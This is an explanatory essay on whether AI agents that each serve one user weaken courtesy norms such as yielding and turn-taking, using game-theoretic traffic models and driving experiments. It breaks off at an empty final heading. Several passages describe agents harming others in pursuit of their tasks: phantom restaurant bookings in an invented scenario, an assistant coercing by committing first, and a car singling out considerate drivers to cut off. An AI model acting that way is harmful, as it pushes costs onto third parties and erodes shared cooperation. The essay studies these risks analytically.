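# Courtesy norms among many AI agents that each serve a different user

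## What courtesy norms do and why agents loyal to one user might weaken them

A courtesy norm is an informal, mostly unenforced expectation that people give up a small advantage to others. Drivers let someone merge, shoppers stand in line, and friends who like different restaurants take turns choosing. AI agents now handle some of these encounters. In August 2026, for example, Yelp began letting users book a restaurant table or join a waitlist in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026).

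Popular restaurants are an everyday case where many such agents may want the same thing at once. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon on a Monday in November, just as the restaurant released its tables. Every attempt failed, and a month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds. Barmann found it hard to believe that people had made all the bookings by hand. Agents may have made some of them, but nobody has shown which, and a popular restaurant can sell out quickly without agents. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, makes a firmer complaint in the same article. She says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a party of two holding a table for five that someone else could have used.

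The question is whether courtesy norms will last when each person has an agent that works only for them. A user-loyal agent is an AI agent that acts for one user and gives that user's interests more weight than other people's. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most of the newer systems at issue are LLM agents, which are large language models that take actions, often over many steps, to carry out a task.

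### Yielding, queuing and turn-taking

A party yields when it lets another go first although it could have gone first itself, as a driver does when waiting at a narrow bridge. Parties queue when they accept service in order of arrival. They take turns, or alternate, when they meet repeatedly and one yields this time and the other yields the next.

People get different things back for these courtesies. A driver who waves a stranger through will probably never get anything back from that stranger. Someone in a queue benefits at once, because the people behind are holding back too. When two people alternate, the return comes later and from the same person, so alternation is the easiest courtesy to justify on selfish grounds, provided both sides remember whose turn it is. The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley explained such rules as a way to save effort. As the Stanford Encyclopedia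 of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts their view, agreeing to alternate takes two people who want different things less effort than using threats and promises every time.

Philosophers distinguish conventions from social norms. David Lewis analysed a convention as a solution to a coordination problem, which each person wants to follow if the others do. Nobody needs to enforce the use of a local sign language, for example, because someone who abandons it can't communicate. A social norm requires behaviour that is rarely in a person's immediate interest. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that norms of this kind arise where self-centred choices would leave everyone worse off, and that sanctions back them.

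In Cristina Bicchieri's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people prefer to follow a norm only if they believe that enough others follow it in that kind of situation and that enough others expect them to follow it, and may be willing to punish them if they don't. The preference can disappear when those beliefs do. The encyclopedia gives the example of an honest community that a large group of thieves moves into. After a while, people stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves, so the norm disappears without anyone having argued against it.

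Some courtesies are conventions that even a wholly selfish agent has every reason to follow, such as keeping to the usual side of a corridor. Others are norms that require people to give something up, such as letting a stranger in from a side road. Queuing is a mixture of the two. People need some order of service, and first come, first served is as good as most, but anyone who could slip in ahead loses time by waiting, so queuing also depends on other people's disapproval of those who jump the queue. Agents loyal to one user are therefore more likely to weaken norms than conventions, because following a norm can put their user at a disadvantage.

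### Three situations in words

In a chicken game, each side prefers that the other yields, but both lose most if neither does. Two drivers who reach a one-lane bridge at the same time are in this position. Yielding can be the selfish choice if the other driver is clearly not going to stop.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting means taking the option that benefits oneself at the expense of the other party or the group. Yet both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two roommates deciding whether to clean a shared bathroom face something like this, at least on any one day. Repetition changes the situation, because a roommate who skips the cleaning today has to live with the other tomorrow.

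A commons is a shared resource that anyone can use and that overuse degrades or destroys. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) treats restaurant seats as a commons in an invented scenario. On a Friday evening in 2027, three rival AI reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings so that their own users have the most confirmed seats. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that isn't there. Restaurants that appear fully booked are partly empty, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system meets its own objective. The scenario isn't evidence about real booking systems, but it illustrates how a commons can be damaged when each user loses almost nothing by taking more and everyone shares the harm.

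### What keeps people courteous

One influential hypothesis is that cooperative norms begin in close-knit groups, where people expect to meet again and can retaliate if they are treated badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sanctions also work best in such groups because members know each other and can see who did what. Even there, someone has to impose the sanctions. Telling off a queue-jumper is unpleasant, so everyone in the line would rather someone else did it.

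Reputation depends on what others can see. Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) tested this with a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Proposers could offer an even split of $5 each, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Most participants thought others would consider both the even split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders could see that they had chosen it. When responders could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, the $8 and $2 division became the most common choice. The study involved no machines, but an agent could similarly hide its user's part in a decision. Other diners can see that a table has been taken, but not whether its new holder grabbed it, told an agent to grab it, or had no idea that the agent would.

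People also follow norms when nobody is watching. One explanation is that they have internalised the norm and would feel guilt or shame at breaking it. Bicchieri's explanation is that people learn a cooperative habit in a small group and then carry it into new encounters as a default, until it clearly does them more harm than good. On either account, the norm restrains the person who acts, so a user who delegates may never face the awkward moment when they would have held back. Similarly, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunter-gatherers still recognised the norm of sharing their prey but avoided situations where it applied by hunting alone.

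Effort also restrains people. Holding five tables until one's friends make up their minds takes five bookings and four cancellations, and most people can't be bothered. The best evidence on what happens when such effort disappears comes from public offices. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe how agents make it easier to learn a government's rules, comply with them, and bear the emotional strain of bureaucracy. When requests take less effort, people often make more of them. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, well before LLM agents, reports rose by 33%.

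Schmitz and colleagues then collected 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or other credible sources attributed a surge in demand to the public's use of AI. They chose cases partly because somebody had blamed AI, so the collection can't show how much of any surge AI caused. In almost all the cases, people used a language model to write text and did the rest by hand. Claiming a benefit one is owed is also not discourteous. Their closest example to a breach of courtesy is the vexatious litigant, who overwhelms a court by filing many meritless claims, each permissible on its own. Such litigants have so far been rare because filing takes effort.

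### The argument for erosion

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) explains most fully why loyal agents might weaken courtesy norms. Chapter 14, on cooperation, starts from collective action problems, in which society does best if everyone cooperates but an individual can gain by defecting while the others cooperate. The law settles some of these problems. For example, everyone has to pay for goods in a shop, so developers can build that rule into an assistant, and a regulator can penalise any provider that tries to win customers by leaving it out.

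Many other cases have no such rule. Whether someone should buy a ticket for the neighbourhood fireworks when the view from the street is perfectly good depends on the local setting and on what other people do. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could list in advance the constraints that would cover such cases. People settle them through norms, but to an assistant aligned purely with its user, defecting, here by watching without paying, may look rational. The last step of the argument is that assistants give a large set of users a powerful means of pursuing self-interest, without necessarily bringing along the social norms and reputational incentives that usually curb it. The users then collectively end up worse off, even though each assistant serves its own user well.

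The chapter cites as a precedent automated ticket-buying software, which buys large numbers of tickets to resell at a profit. This example shows that fast, high-volume buying can disrupt a queue. It is weaker evidence about the effects of loyalty to ordinary users, because the profits went to the software's developers at consumers' expense.

Agents loyal to one user may also gain by committing first. Suppose Rita and Robert are meeting for dinner, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. Rita's assistant could book sushi a split second before Robert's assistant acts, then insist that the matter is closed. A driver in a game of chicken does the same by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which leaves the other driver no sensible choice but to swerve. Gabriel and colleagues infer that the most successful assistants,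 from their principals' point of view, will be those that commit fastest and most firmly, and they foresee an arms race among providers. Robert may come to trust Rita less, and they may not realise that her assistant is the cause.

They add that cooperation may be easier to lose than to restore. A small change in conditions can tip a group into general defection, and reversing that may take a much larger change. This fits Bicchieri's account. If agents made up a visible share of those pushing ahead, people who had never used one might conclude that nobody waits any more, and stop waiting.

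The chapter contains no measurements of any of this, and two of its premises can fail. One is that the assistant is purely user-aligned, which depends on what developers instruct it to do. The other is that reputational pressure no longer applies when the user delegates. That seems right for anonymous accounts but wrong for a restaurant that takes a name and a card number, because the restaurant can turn the customer away next time even if an assistant made the booking.

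### The argument for more cooperation

The same chapter also argues for the opposite outcome, largely because of the same ability to commit. People find it hard to prove that they will keep a promise, but software can sometimes prove it. In what game theorists call a program equilibrium, each side hands its decision to a program whose choice can depend on the other side's program, so both sides can check an offer to cooperate if the other does. Gabriel and colleagues argue that principals who delegate to such representatives may reach results that are better for at least one of them and worse for neither. Assistants could also search through far more possible agreements than people can face to face.

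Users might also volunteer information, such as travel plans that help networked assistants spread cars across roads, or household routines that help them run appliances when green electricity is plentiful. Assistants might mediate within groups or help recruit enough people to start a joint effort. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) extends the point to users' dealings with companies, where agents could identify common grievances and coordinate complaints or departures, a form of cooperation among users that is quite different from courtesy.

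Whether commitment helps or harms seems to depend on its form. An assistant that says "I have booked sushi and will not move" is coercing the other, while one that says "Sushi tonight, if you choose next time" is offering to take turns. Two assistants with good records could keep to that arrangement more reliably than two forgetful friends, but only if they are in contact and have some reason to believe each other. Rita's and Robert's assistants might well meet both conditions. Two strangers' agents trying to book the same table may each deal only with the booking site. The argument that agents erode courtesy norms depends on far fewer conditions in that setting, because it requires only that each agent get on with its task.

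Existing research doesn't settle whether agents loyal to one user weaken courtesy norms. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes from the literature that AI doesn't consistently erode or strengthen cooperation, and that its effect depends on the incentives, the agent's place in the group and the surrounding institutions. It also raises a difficulty that both arguments leave out. People may feel they owe a machine less, so even a perfectly polite agent and its user could get pushed aside.

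### What a test would need

A direct test of whether loyalty to one user weakens courtesy norms needs agents that serve different users. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, call the relevant property individualized objectives: each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even when these conflict with those of other agents or of the whole system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that jointly write software don't have this property, however different their roles. Individualized objectives may still be identical, as when every agent wants to book the same table. The number of agents also matters, because a turn-taking protocol that works among a few may fail among many, once some learn to get in first by flooding the channel with messages.

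The test also needs a norm that existed beforehand. In an unfamiliar game, agents can't weaken a norm by failing to cooperate, because nobody expected them to cooperate. To check whether a norm exists, researchers can use the method of Krupka and Weber (2013), who asked participants how socially appropriate various actions were and paid them for matching the most common answer. The payment gave participants a reason to report the shared view instead of their own.

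Finally, a test of whether agents weaken courtesy norms needs a comparison with people acting for themselves in the same situation, since people jump queues too. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, though their choice between two roads is a problem of congestion more than of courtesy. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, populations of 50 GPT agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, so users relying on agents would have had the slower journeys.

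## Game theory of yielding and turn-taking in traffic

Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and many of their standard examples come from traffic. Their models usually start with drivers who want only to complete their own trip quickly and safely. A car that acted purely for its passenger would fit this description, so the models give a first idea of which courtesies could last among agents that are each loyal to their own user. The models are less accurate for people, because people also feel guilt, follow habits and enjoy a friendly wave.

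### Chicken in numbers

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes two drivers heading towards each other on a single-lane road. Each can go straight or swerve off the road. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets a benefit b. Swerving takes time and effort worth c, so a driver who swerves gets b − c whatever the other does. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. With b = 10 and c = 4, the payoffs are as follows, with driver A's first:

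| | B goes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |
| **A swerves** | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

Neither driver has a choice that is always best. If the other driver goes straight, a driver gets 6 by swerving and 0 by going straight. If the other swerves, a driver gets 10 by going straight and 6 by swerving. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both drivers want one of them to swerve, but each would prefer it to be the other.

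Strangers who have no way of settling who yields may choose at random, and the game has a third equilibrium in which both do. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, going straight has an average payoff of 10(1 − p), while swerving has a payoff of 6. The two are equal when p = 0.4, or c/b in general. When both drivers go straight 40% of the time, they crash in 16% of their meetings, both swerve in 36%, and exactly one yields in the remaining 48%. Each driver averages 6, the same as they would get by swerving every time, because the losses from crashes cancel the gains from going first.

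A real crash is much worse than a lost trip. If each driver lost 90 in a crash, drivers in this equilibrium would go straight only 4% of the time and crash in about one in 600 meetings. Their average payoff would still be 6. Selfish drivers in this game yield mostly because they fear a crash, so they look more polite when crashes are worse.

Two drivers who alternate do better. Each gets 10 one day and 6 the next, an average of 8. Even a driver who will never use the road again does best to follow the schedule, as long as they expect the other driver to follow it. If A goes straight when it is A's turn to yield, B is going straight too, and A gets 0 instead of 6. If A swerves when it is A's turn to go, A gets 6 instead of 10. Alternating is hard to start, because one driver has to yield first and the other has to understand this as the first in a series of turns.

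### Taking away the crash

Shirado and colleagues model automatic emergency steering by having both cars swerve at the last moment if neither driver does. Both drivers then lose some time, c*, and get b − c*. If c* = 3, two drivers who go straight get 7 each instead of 0, and the other payoffs stay the same.

A driver now does best by going straight whatever the other driver does, getting 7 instead of 6 if the other goes straight and 10 instead of 6 if the other yields. Two selfish drivers therefore both go straight and get 7 each. This is better for strangers, who averaged 6 before and sometimes crashed, but worse for pairs who used to alternate and averaged 8. Those pairs would still do better by alternating, but the driver whose turn it is to yield can now gain by refusing.

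Whether alternation survives depends on how likely the two are to meet again. Call this probability δ, and suppose that once either driver goes out of turn, both go straight at every later meeting. A driver who yields gives up 1 today, taking 6 instead of 7. If there is a next meeting, the driver gains 3, taking 10 instead of 7. Yielding is worthwhile if 3δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 1/3. Written out for the whole series of meetings, the condition is

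(b − c + δb) / (1 − δ²) ≥ (b − c*) / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (c − c*)/c*.

Neighbours who share a lane will easily meet this condition, but two strangers on a motorway probably won't, so a user-loyal car has no selfish reason to yield to them. The threshold also depends heavily on c*, the cost of the automatic swerve. It is about 14% if c* is 3.5 and 60% if c* is 2.5. Once c* falls to 2, which is half of c, alternation brings no benefit, because two drivers who both go straight already average 8. Below 2, alternation wastes time.

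If the automatic swerve instead reduces a driver's payoff more than yielding by hand does, say by 5 rather than 4, two drivers who go straight get only 5 each. The game is then chicken again, but without the crash, and drivers once more need no patience to alternate. Shirado and colleagues created this case by having the cars brake and then crawl through the automatic swerve. The next section covers the experiment in which they tested these predictions on people.

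The game with automatic steering is called a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike in the textbook version, mutual cooperation leaves both drivers worse off than mutual defection. Two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, while two who both go straight get 7 each. Teaching every car to yield would therefore make everyone slightly worse off. The drivers gain as a pair only if exactly one of them yields, and both gain only if they take turns yielding over time.

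*How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues) studies an almost identical game, in which two people repeatedly choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each gets 0. If they split up, the one on the freeway gets 300 and the other loses 100. Subtracting 7 from the payoffs with automatic steering and multiplying by 100 gives the same three numbers. The only difference is that two people who both take the side road lose 200 each, while two drivers who both swerve would lose 100 each. Alternation therefore becomes worthwhile at the same chance of meeting again, 1/3.

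Helbing and colleagues conjecture that players of such games tend to develop alternation if their combined payoff is higher when they split up than when both choose the better option. The driving example meets this condition, with combined payoffs of 16 and 14. In their laboratory sessions, people tended to crowd onto the freeway at first, and often learned to take turns after many rounds. One pair, whom Helbing and colleagues present as representative, settled into steady alternation only after about round 220 of 300. Participants played for themselves and kept the same partner throughout, so doubt about meeting again hardly explains the delay. People who already have a habit of taking turns could avoid those 220 rounds, but would be slow to rebuild the habit if they lost it.

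### Cars that always yield

Suppose drivers in a large population meet at random and play the earlier game of chicken with crashes. A manufacturer then sells cars that always yield, and nobody can tell them from other cars. The remaining drivers, who are still selfish, soon notice that going straight has become safer, so they do it more often. They stop adjusting when going straight and swerving again have the same expected payoff, which happens when 40% of all cars go straight, as before. If a share s of cars always yields, each of the others goes straight with probability 0.4/(1 − s).

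| Cars that always yield | Other cars going straight | All cars going straight | Meetings ending in a crash | Average payoff, other cars | Average payoff, yielding cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 16% | 6 | – |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 16% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 4% | 8 | 6 |

Selfish drivers already yielded 60% of the time, so up to 60% of cars can start yielding every time without preventing any crashes. Up to that point, the polite cars only take over yielding that others would have done anyway. The other drivers exploit them by going straight more often, but they benefit only until the crash rate returns to its old level.

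As the share of polite cars rises above 60%, crashes become rarer, but only the cars that never yield benefit. At 80%, those cars average 8 and the polite cars still get 6. The overall average is then 6.4, the highest the population can reach without some way of deciding who goes first. If every car yielded, the average would fall back to 6, because when two cars met, both would leave the road and nobody would use it.

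The result changes if drivers can recognise the polite cars. Other drivers can then go straight whenever they meet one and remain careful with each other. With 20% polite cars, crashes fall from 16% to about 10% of meetings, and the other drivers average 6.8, while the polite cars still get 6. Recognition thus makes courtesy useful from the first polite car onwards, although all of the benefit goes to the other drivers.

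*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which human drivers responded differently to automated vehicles only when they could identify them by sight. The paper also describes lane changing as a social dilemma, in which cooperation makes traffic safer overall but lets aggressive drivers exploit cooperative ones.

### Getting in first

A driver can also win at chicken by throwing out the steering wheel, as in Gabriel and colleagues' example. The other driver then gets 0 by going straight or 6 by swerving, and so swerves, which gives the committed driver 10. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, both get 0, so the tactic works only for a driver who does it first and is seen to do so.

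Ordinary drivers can get others to yield by approaching fast because, as Shirado and colleagues explain, people expect a fast car to keep going and get out of its way. A planning program can discover this tactic without anyone intending it. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) reviews earlier work in which an autonomous car learned what a human driver wanted, predicted how that driver would react to each manoeuvre, and chose its own accordingly. Depending on its objective, such a car can end up cutting people off, blocking them, or leaving a gap to signal that the human should go.

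Cars can be committed to yielding too. If everyone knows that a car will always stop for a person in front of it, a pedestrian can safely step out first. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a physical vehicle. A sequential chicken model could explain when pedestrians yielded, and their yielding followed the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. This suggests that people treat an autonomous vehicle as an opponent in the game, though it doesn't establish that they take advantage of one that yields.

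Automatic steering prevents the crash and also removes the aggressive driver's advantage. If A commits to going straight, B can go straight too and get 7, rather than 6 for swerving. Automatic steering therefore weakens the selfish reasons for both taking turns and bullying, and which effect matters more depends on how drivers behaved before it was introduced.

### Rules that break the tie

Drivers can avoid the contest if they all use the same feature of the situation to decide who goes first, such as which car arrived first or which is on the right. The feature only has to be visible to both drivers and pick out one of them, even if it has nothing to do with who is in a hurry. First come, first served works at a narrow bridge if the order of arrival is obvious, but it can also make drivers compete earlier, by speeding up to arrive first.

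A traffic light is a cleaner solution because it works even if the same drivers never meet again. Suppose it shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. The driver at the red light knows that the other will go, so they would get 0 by going and 6 by waiting. The driver at the green light gets 10 by going and 6 by waiting. Over many crossings, both average 8, as they would by alternating. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium because each driver does best by following their own signal, provided that the others follow theirs.

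Puelma Touzel's *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* uses the same idea to define a social norm as a prescription for what to do on seeing a signal, together with a description of what the other person will do. Following the prescription is rational only if it is the best choice given the description. This is close to Bicchieri's view that people follow a norm when they expect others to follow it, but here the expectation affects behavior only through self-interest.

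Puelma Touzel also works out the limits of such a norm. In one version of chicken, two drivers who both stop get 3 each. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.5, and if neither stops, both get 0. Since both stopping gives the highest total, a light that sometimes showed red to both would raise their combined payoff. But a driver who sees red may then suspect that the other has also stopped, and be tempted to go. If the light never shows green to both, obeying it remains rational only while it shows red to both less than half the time.

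Real junctions need more than one rule. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* describes a program that generates give-way rules for a simulated junction and looks for a set that is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once most drivers follow it, drivers who break it gain no advantage. Across 1,000 runs with a population of prudent drivers, the program took an average of 54 rounds to settle on such a set and found an average of 89 different games per run. Some games depended on each other, as when a car has to be ready for the car in front to stop and give way to a third.

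All these rules enforce themselves because breaking them leads to a crash. If automatic steering prevents the crash, a driver who ignores a red light gets a payoff of 7 instead of 6, so the light needs a penalty behind it. Any penalty greater than 1 is enough to make drivers obey again. Many queues outside traffic have the same weakness, since someone who pushes in at a bakery counter doesn't collide with anybody.

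### Selfish routing

Drivers can also slow each other down without ever meeting, through their choice of route. In the economist Arthur Pigou's classic example, two roads connect the same two places. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do. Since the short road never takes more than an hour, selfish drivers all choose it, and every trip takes an hour.

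If x is the share of drivers on the short road, the average time in hours is x² + (1 − x). This is lowest at x = 1/2, when half the drivers take an hour and the others take half an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. Selfish drivers don't reach this division, because anyone on the long road could save nearly half an hour by switching. They stay at a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route.

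The courteous choice here is to take the long road. It takes an hour, the same as the short road when everyone uses it, so courteous drivers are no worse off than in the selfish outcome. Even the first of them shortens the trip for those on the short road. If 20% of drivers take the long road, the short road takes 48 minutes, and the average falls to just over 50 minutes. The other drivers can't cancel this improvement as they did in chicken, because they were all on the short road already.

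All of the saving still goes to drivers on the short road. They could share it by alternating, so that everyone took the short road every other day and averaged 45 minutes. Two people can learn to do that, as Helbing and colleagues found, but thousands of commuters can't tell whose turn it is or who skipped their turn on the long road. A navigation app could keep track for them, but one that served each user separately would send them all down the short road. A toll on the short road worth half an hour of a driver's time would also divide the traffic in half, without anyone having to be considerate.

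### Building courtesy into cars

Engineers who want considerate cars often borrow a measure from social psychology. Social value orientation expresses as an angle how much weight someone puts on another's payoff relative to their own. In the form used by Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, a car with angle φ tries to maximise

R = r(own) × cos φ + r(others) × sin φ.

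At 0 degrees, the car counts only its own payoff, r(own). At 45 degrees, it weighs its own payoff and the payoff of others equally, and at 90 degrees it counts only the payoff of others. Negative angles describe a driver who is willing to give up some of their own payoff to make others worse off.

In the game with automatic steering, a little consideration is enough to make a car yield. If the other car is going straight, yielding lowers a car's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. By the formula, a considerate car yields if 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which is true of any angle above about 18 degrees. At that angle, the car values the other's gain a third as much as its own. This has the same effect as a one-in-three chance of meeting again, but it also works between strangers.

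The car still prefers to go straight if the other swerves, since it gains 4 and the other loses nothing. Two considerate cars are therefore back in a game like chicken, where one should yield but they have no way to settle which. At 45 degrees, neither car minds which goes first, but they still need a rule to decide. At 90 degrees, they may both swerve and get 6 each, when two selfish cars would have got 7. Two people who hold a door for each other and both stand waiting have the same problem.

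Calderone and Oishi studied games in which each player chooses a quantity, such as how hard to steer, and costs depend on the squares and products of those quantities. They worked out how the equilibrium shifts as two players give more weight to each other's costs. The equilibrium actions stay bounded in some games, but in others they grow without limit as the angles that set those weights approach certain values, even though both players mean well. Designers therefore can't assume that a small increase in a car's concern for others will change its behaviour only slightly.

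Toghi and colleagues trained simulated cars to help another vehicle merge onto a highway. The cars learned by trial and error over 15,000 episodes, with rewards for their own driving, the progress of others and a successful merge. Typically, one car learned to slow down and change lanes to open a gap, while others sped up to make room. The share of merges that failed was 74.4% with only one altruistic car and 12.2% when all the autonomous cars were altruistic. Cars on the highway also travelled further on average when the autonomous cars were altruistic than when they were selfish, even though some had slowed down to let the other vehicle in. An intermediate level of altruism gave the fewest crashes and failed merges.

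The improvement was this large partly because of the set-up. Toghi and colleagues deliberately chose situations in which no single car could make room alone, and a car that failed to merge hit a barrier because vehicles in the simulation couldn't stop. The reward for a successful merge was also about ten times as large as the other rewards. Most importantly for the question of exploitation, the simulated human drivers followed fixed rules, so they couldn't learn to push ahead when autonomous cars would give way.

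*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of highway where cars joining and leaving cross each other's paths. Drivers passing through in the outer lane can stay there or move to the inner lane to avoid the disruption. Too many selfish drivers move over, which adds to the total delay. A central controller directs the altruistic cars to minimise that delay, and the other drivers respond by choosing whichever option is quicker for them.

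In Wang and colleagues' numerical example, total delay stayed flat until about 60% of the through cars in the outer lane were altruistic, then fell to its lowest level at around 70%. Each altruistic car that stays in the outer lane lets a selfish driver move over, so the total doesn't change until no selfish drivers are left there. The same thing happens in the table of cars that always yield, although the matching figure of 60% is a coincidence. Their formula for the first threshold gives the share of drivers who would have stayed in the outer lane if all of them were selfish. That share is zero in Pigou's example, so even a small share of altruistic drivers reduces delay there.

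Between the two thresholds, the altruistic cars' own delays grew considerably while total delay across all cars fell. In another example, with cars and drivers of several different social value orientations, the improvement began only at about 75%. Someone choosing a car for their own convenience would have little reason to choose an altruistic one before that point.

Neither simulation had agents working for different users. Toghi and colleagues gave their cars a common policy and rewarded them for the same merge, while Wang and colleagues put theirs under one controller. Neither simulation started with a courtesy norm. Both are evidence of what a coordinated fleet could achieve for other road users, but they don't address who would order such a fleet to be generous.

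A car can also estimate other drivers' social value orientation to help judge whether they mean to yield. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, estimate a driver's orientation angle from how far that driver and the autonomous car each move forward from one moment to the next, then combine it with distance, speed and acceleration. The method is meant to make lane changes safer and smoother, and in simulation it did better than existing methods on safety and efficiency. But a car could also use the estimate to pick out drivers it can safely push in front of. If many cars did this, the most considerate drivers would be cut off most often.

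### What such models assume

Modellers have to put numbers on safety, time and comfort, and their choice of numbers can determine the result. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives an example in which one car can yield or accelerate while another merges early or late. Depending on when the other car merges, the first car gets 2 or 5 for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating. With these payoffs even a selfish car always yields, so there is no conflict to study. In the driving example above, lowering c* from 3 to 2 made turn-taking pointless.

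The simple games also assume that both drivers have the same payoffs and know them. Real courtesy often depends on the payoffs being different. People let an ambulance through, or someone who is obviously late, and strict alternation would be a poor substitute for this. Lin and Tian describe more elaborate models in which a car estimates what others intend and updates the estimate as they creep forward or hesitate. Those models fit real junctions better, but they still treat yielding as something each driver does in their own interest.

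An equilibrium may also take a long time to reach. Wang, He and Li describe theirs as the long-term result of repeated adjustments, which may not hold at every moment in real traffic. They fitted and checked their model against a traffic simulator, and say it suits freely flowing traffic better than queues. Drivers who grew up with a norm of letting people merge might keep doing so for years after it stopped benefiting them, or might stop much sooner if they felt the machines were taking advantage of them.

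## Experiments with people who hand decisions to machines

Real drivers might keep taking turns even after a machine has removed their selfish reason to do so. Shirado and colleagues tested this with 150 pairs of people, who drove palm-sized robot cars over the internet using onboard cameras. Each pair's cars drove towards each other on a single-lane road, as in the game of chicken, and a car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed.

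Each pair drove ten rounds together. A driver's bonus for each round started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end. Drivers who crashed or took longer than 30 seconds earned nothing for that round.

The researchers assigned pairs at random to one of four kinds of car. Manual cars gave only a warning when another car was close. Cars with automatic braking also stopped once, at a fixed distance, and left the driver to decide what to do next. Cars with automatic steering swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver hadn't. The fourth kind had both systems. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver saw only while the sender's car was in view. Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it.

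This is fairly close to the question of courtesy among agents that each serve a different user, since each car served one driver and people already have a norm of letting each other through on the road. But the machines were simple safety systems that took over briefly and didn't pursue a goal for anyone.

### Turn-taking with brakes and steering

Under manual control without messages, one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds, and 10.7% of rounds ended in a crash. In most of the rest, both drivers swerved and left the road between them unused. Shirado and colleagues counted turn-taking only where the drivers alternated in giving way, either every round or every two rounds. The table gives the share of rounds that belonged to such a sequence, and each figure comes from 15 pairs.

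| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which one driver yielded from 34.6% to 48.6%. Its effect on turn-taking could have been chance. Messages made a large difference in both manual cars and cars with automatic braking. A driver who swerved early and slowly gave the other driver time to notice and go ahead. Exchanging messages made the other driver more likely to yield in return in the next round.

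Automatic steering disrupted both steps. Drivers sped up, and at least 96% of the time they were still on the road when the warning came. When one driver did swerve early, it was usually too late for the other to take advantage. Drivers sent at least one message 42.3% of the time in manual cars but 15.3% of the time with automatic steering, and the cars often passed each other before the message could appear.

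Automatic steering reduced reciprocity, but drivers who had it collided less and finished about 2.5 seconds sooner on average. Among pairs with messages, it raised earnings from $0.558 to $0.654 per round. Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than those in other conditions who took turns. In the earlier model's terms, the automatic swerve probably cost less than half as much as yielding by hand. If so, taking turns would only have slowed these drivers down.

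Shirado and colleagues also describe manual drivers as paying a 14.7% "surcharge" for the opportunity to reciprocate. Those drivers didn't choose manual cars, though, so the figure measures what they lost, not what they would have been willing to pay. In a survey after the game, people were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of their own earnings, which is some evidence that they valued courtesy for its own sake.

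The researchers also scored each driver's behaviour as a social value orientation angle, treating scores within 2.5 degrees of zero as pure self-interest. The share of scores in that range rose from 13.6% in manual cars to 79.3% in cars with automatic steering. Part of this increase comes from the scoring method, which gave drivers no credit when their machine's swerve helped the other car, because they hadn't intended the help. Two drivers who both left the swerve to their machines would therefore score close to zero, regardless of how they felt about each other.

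### After the steering assistance is gone

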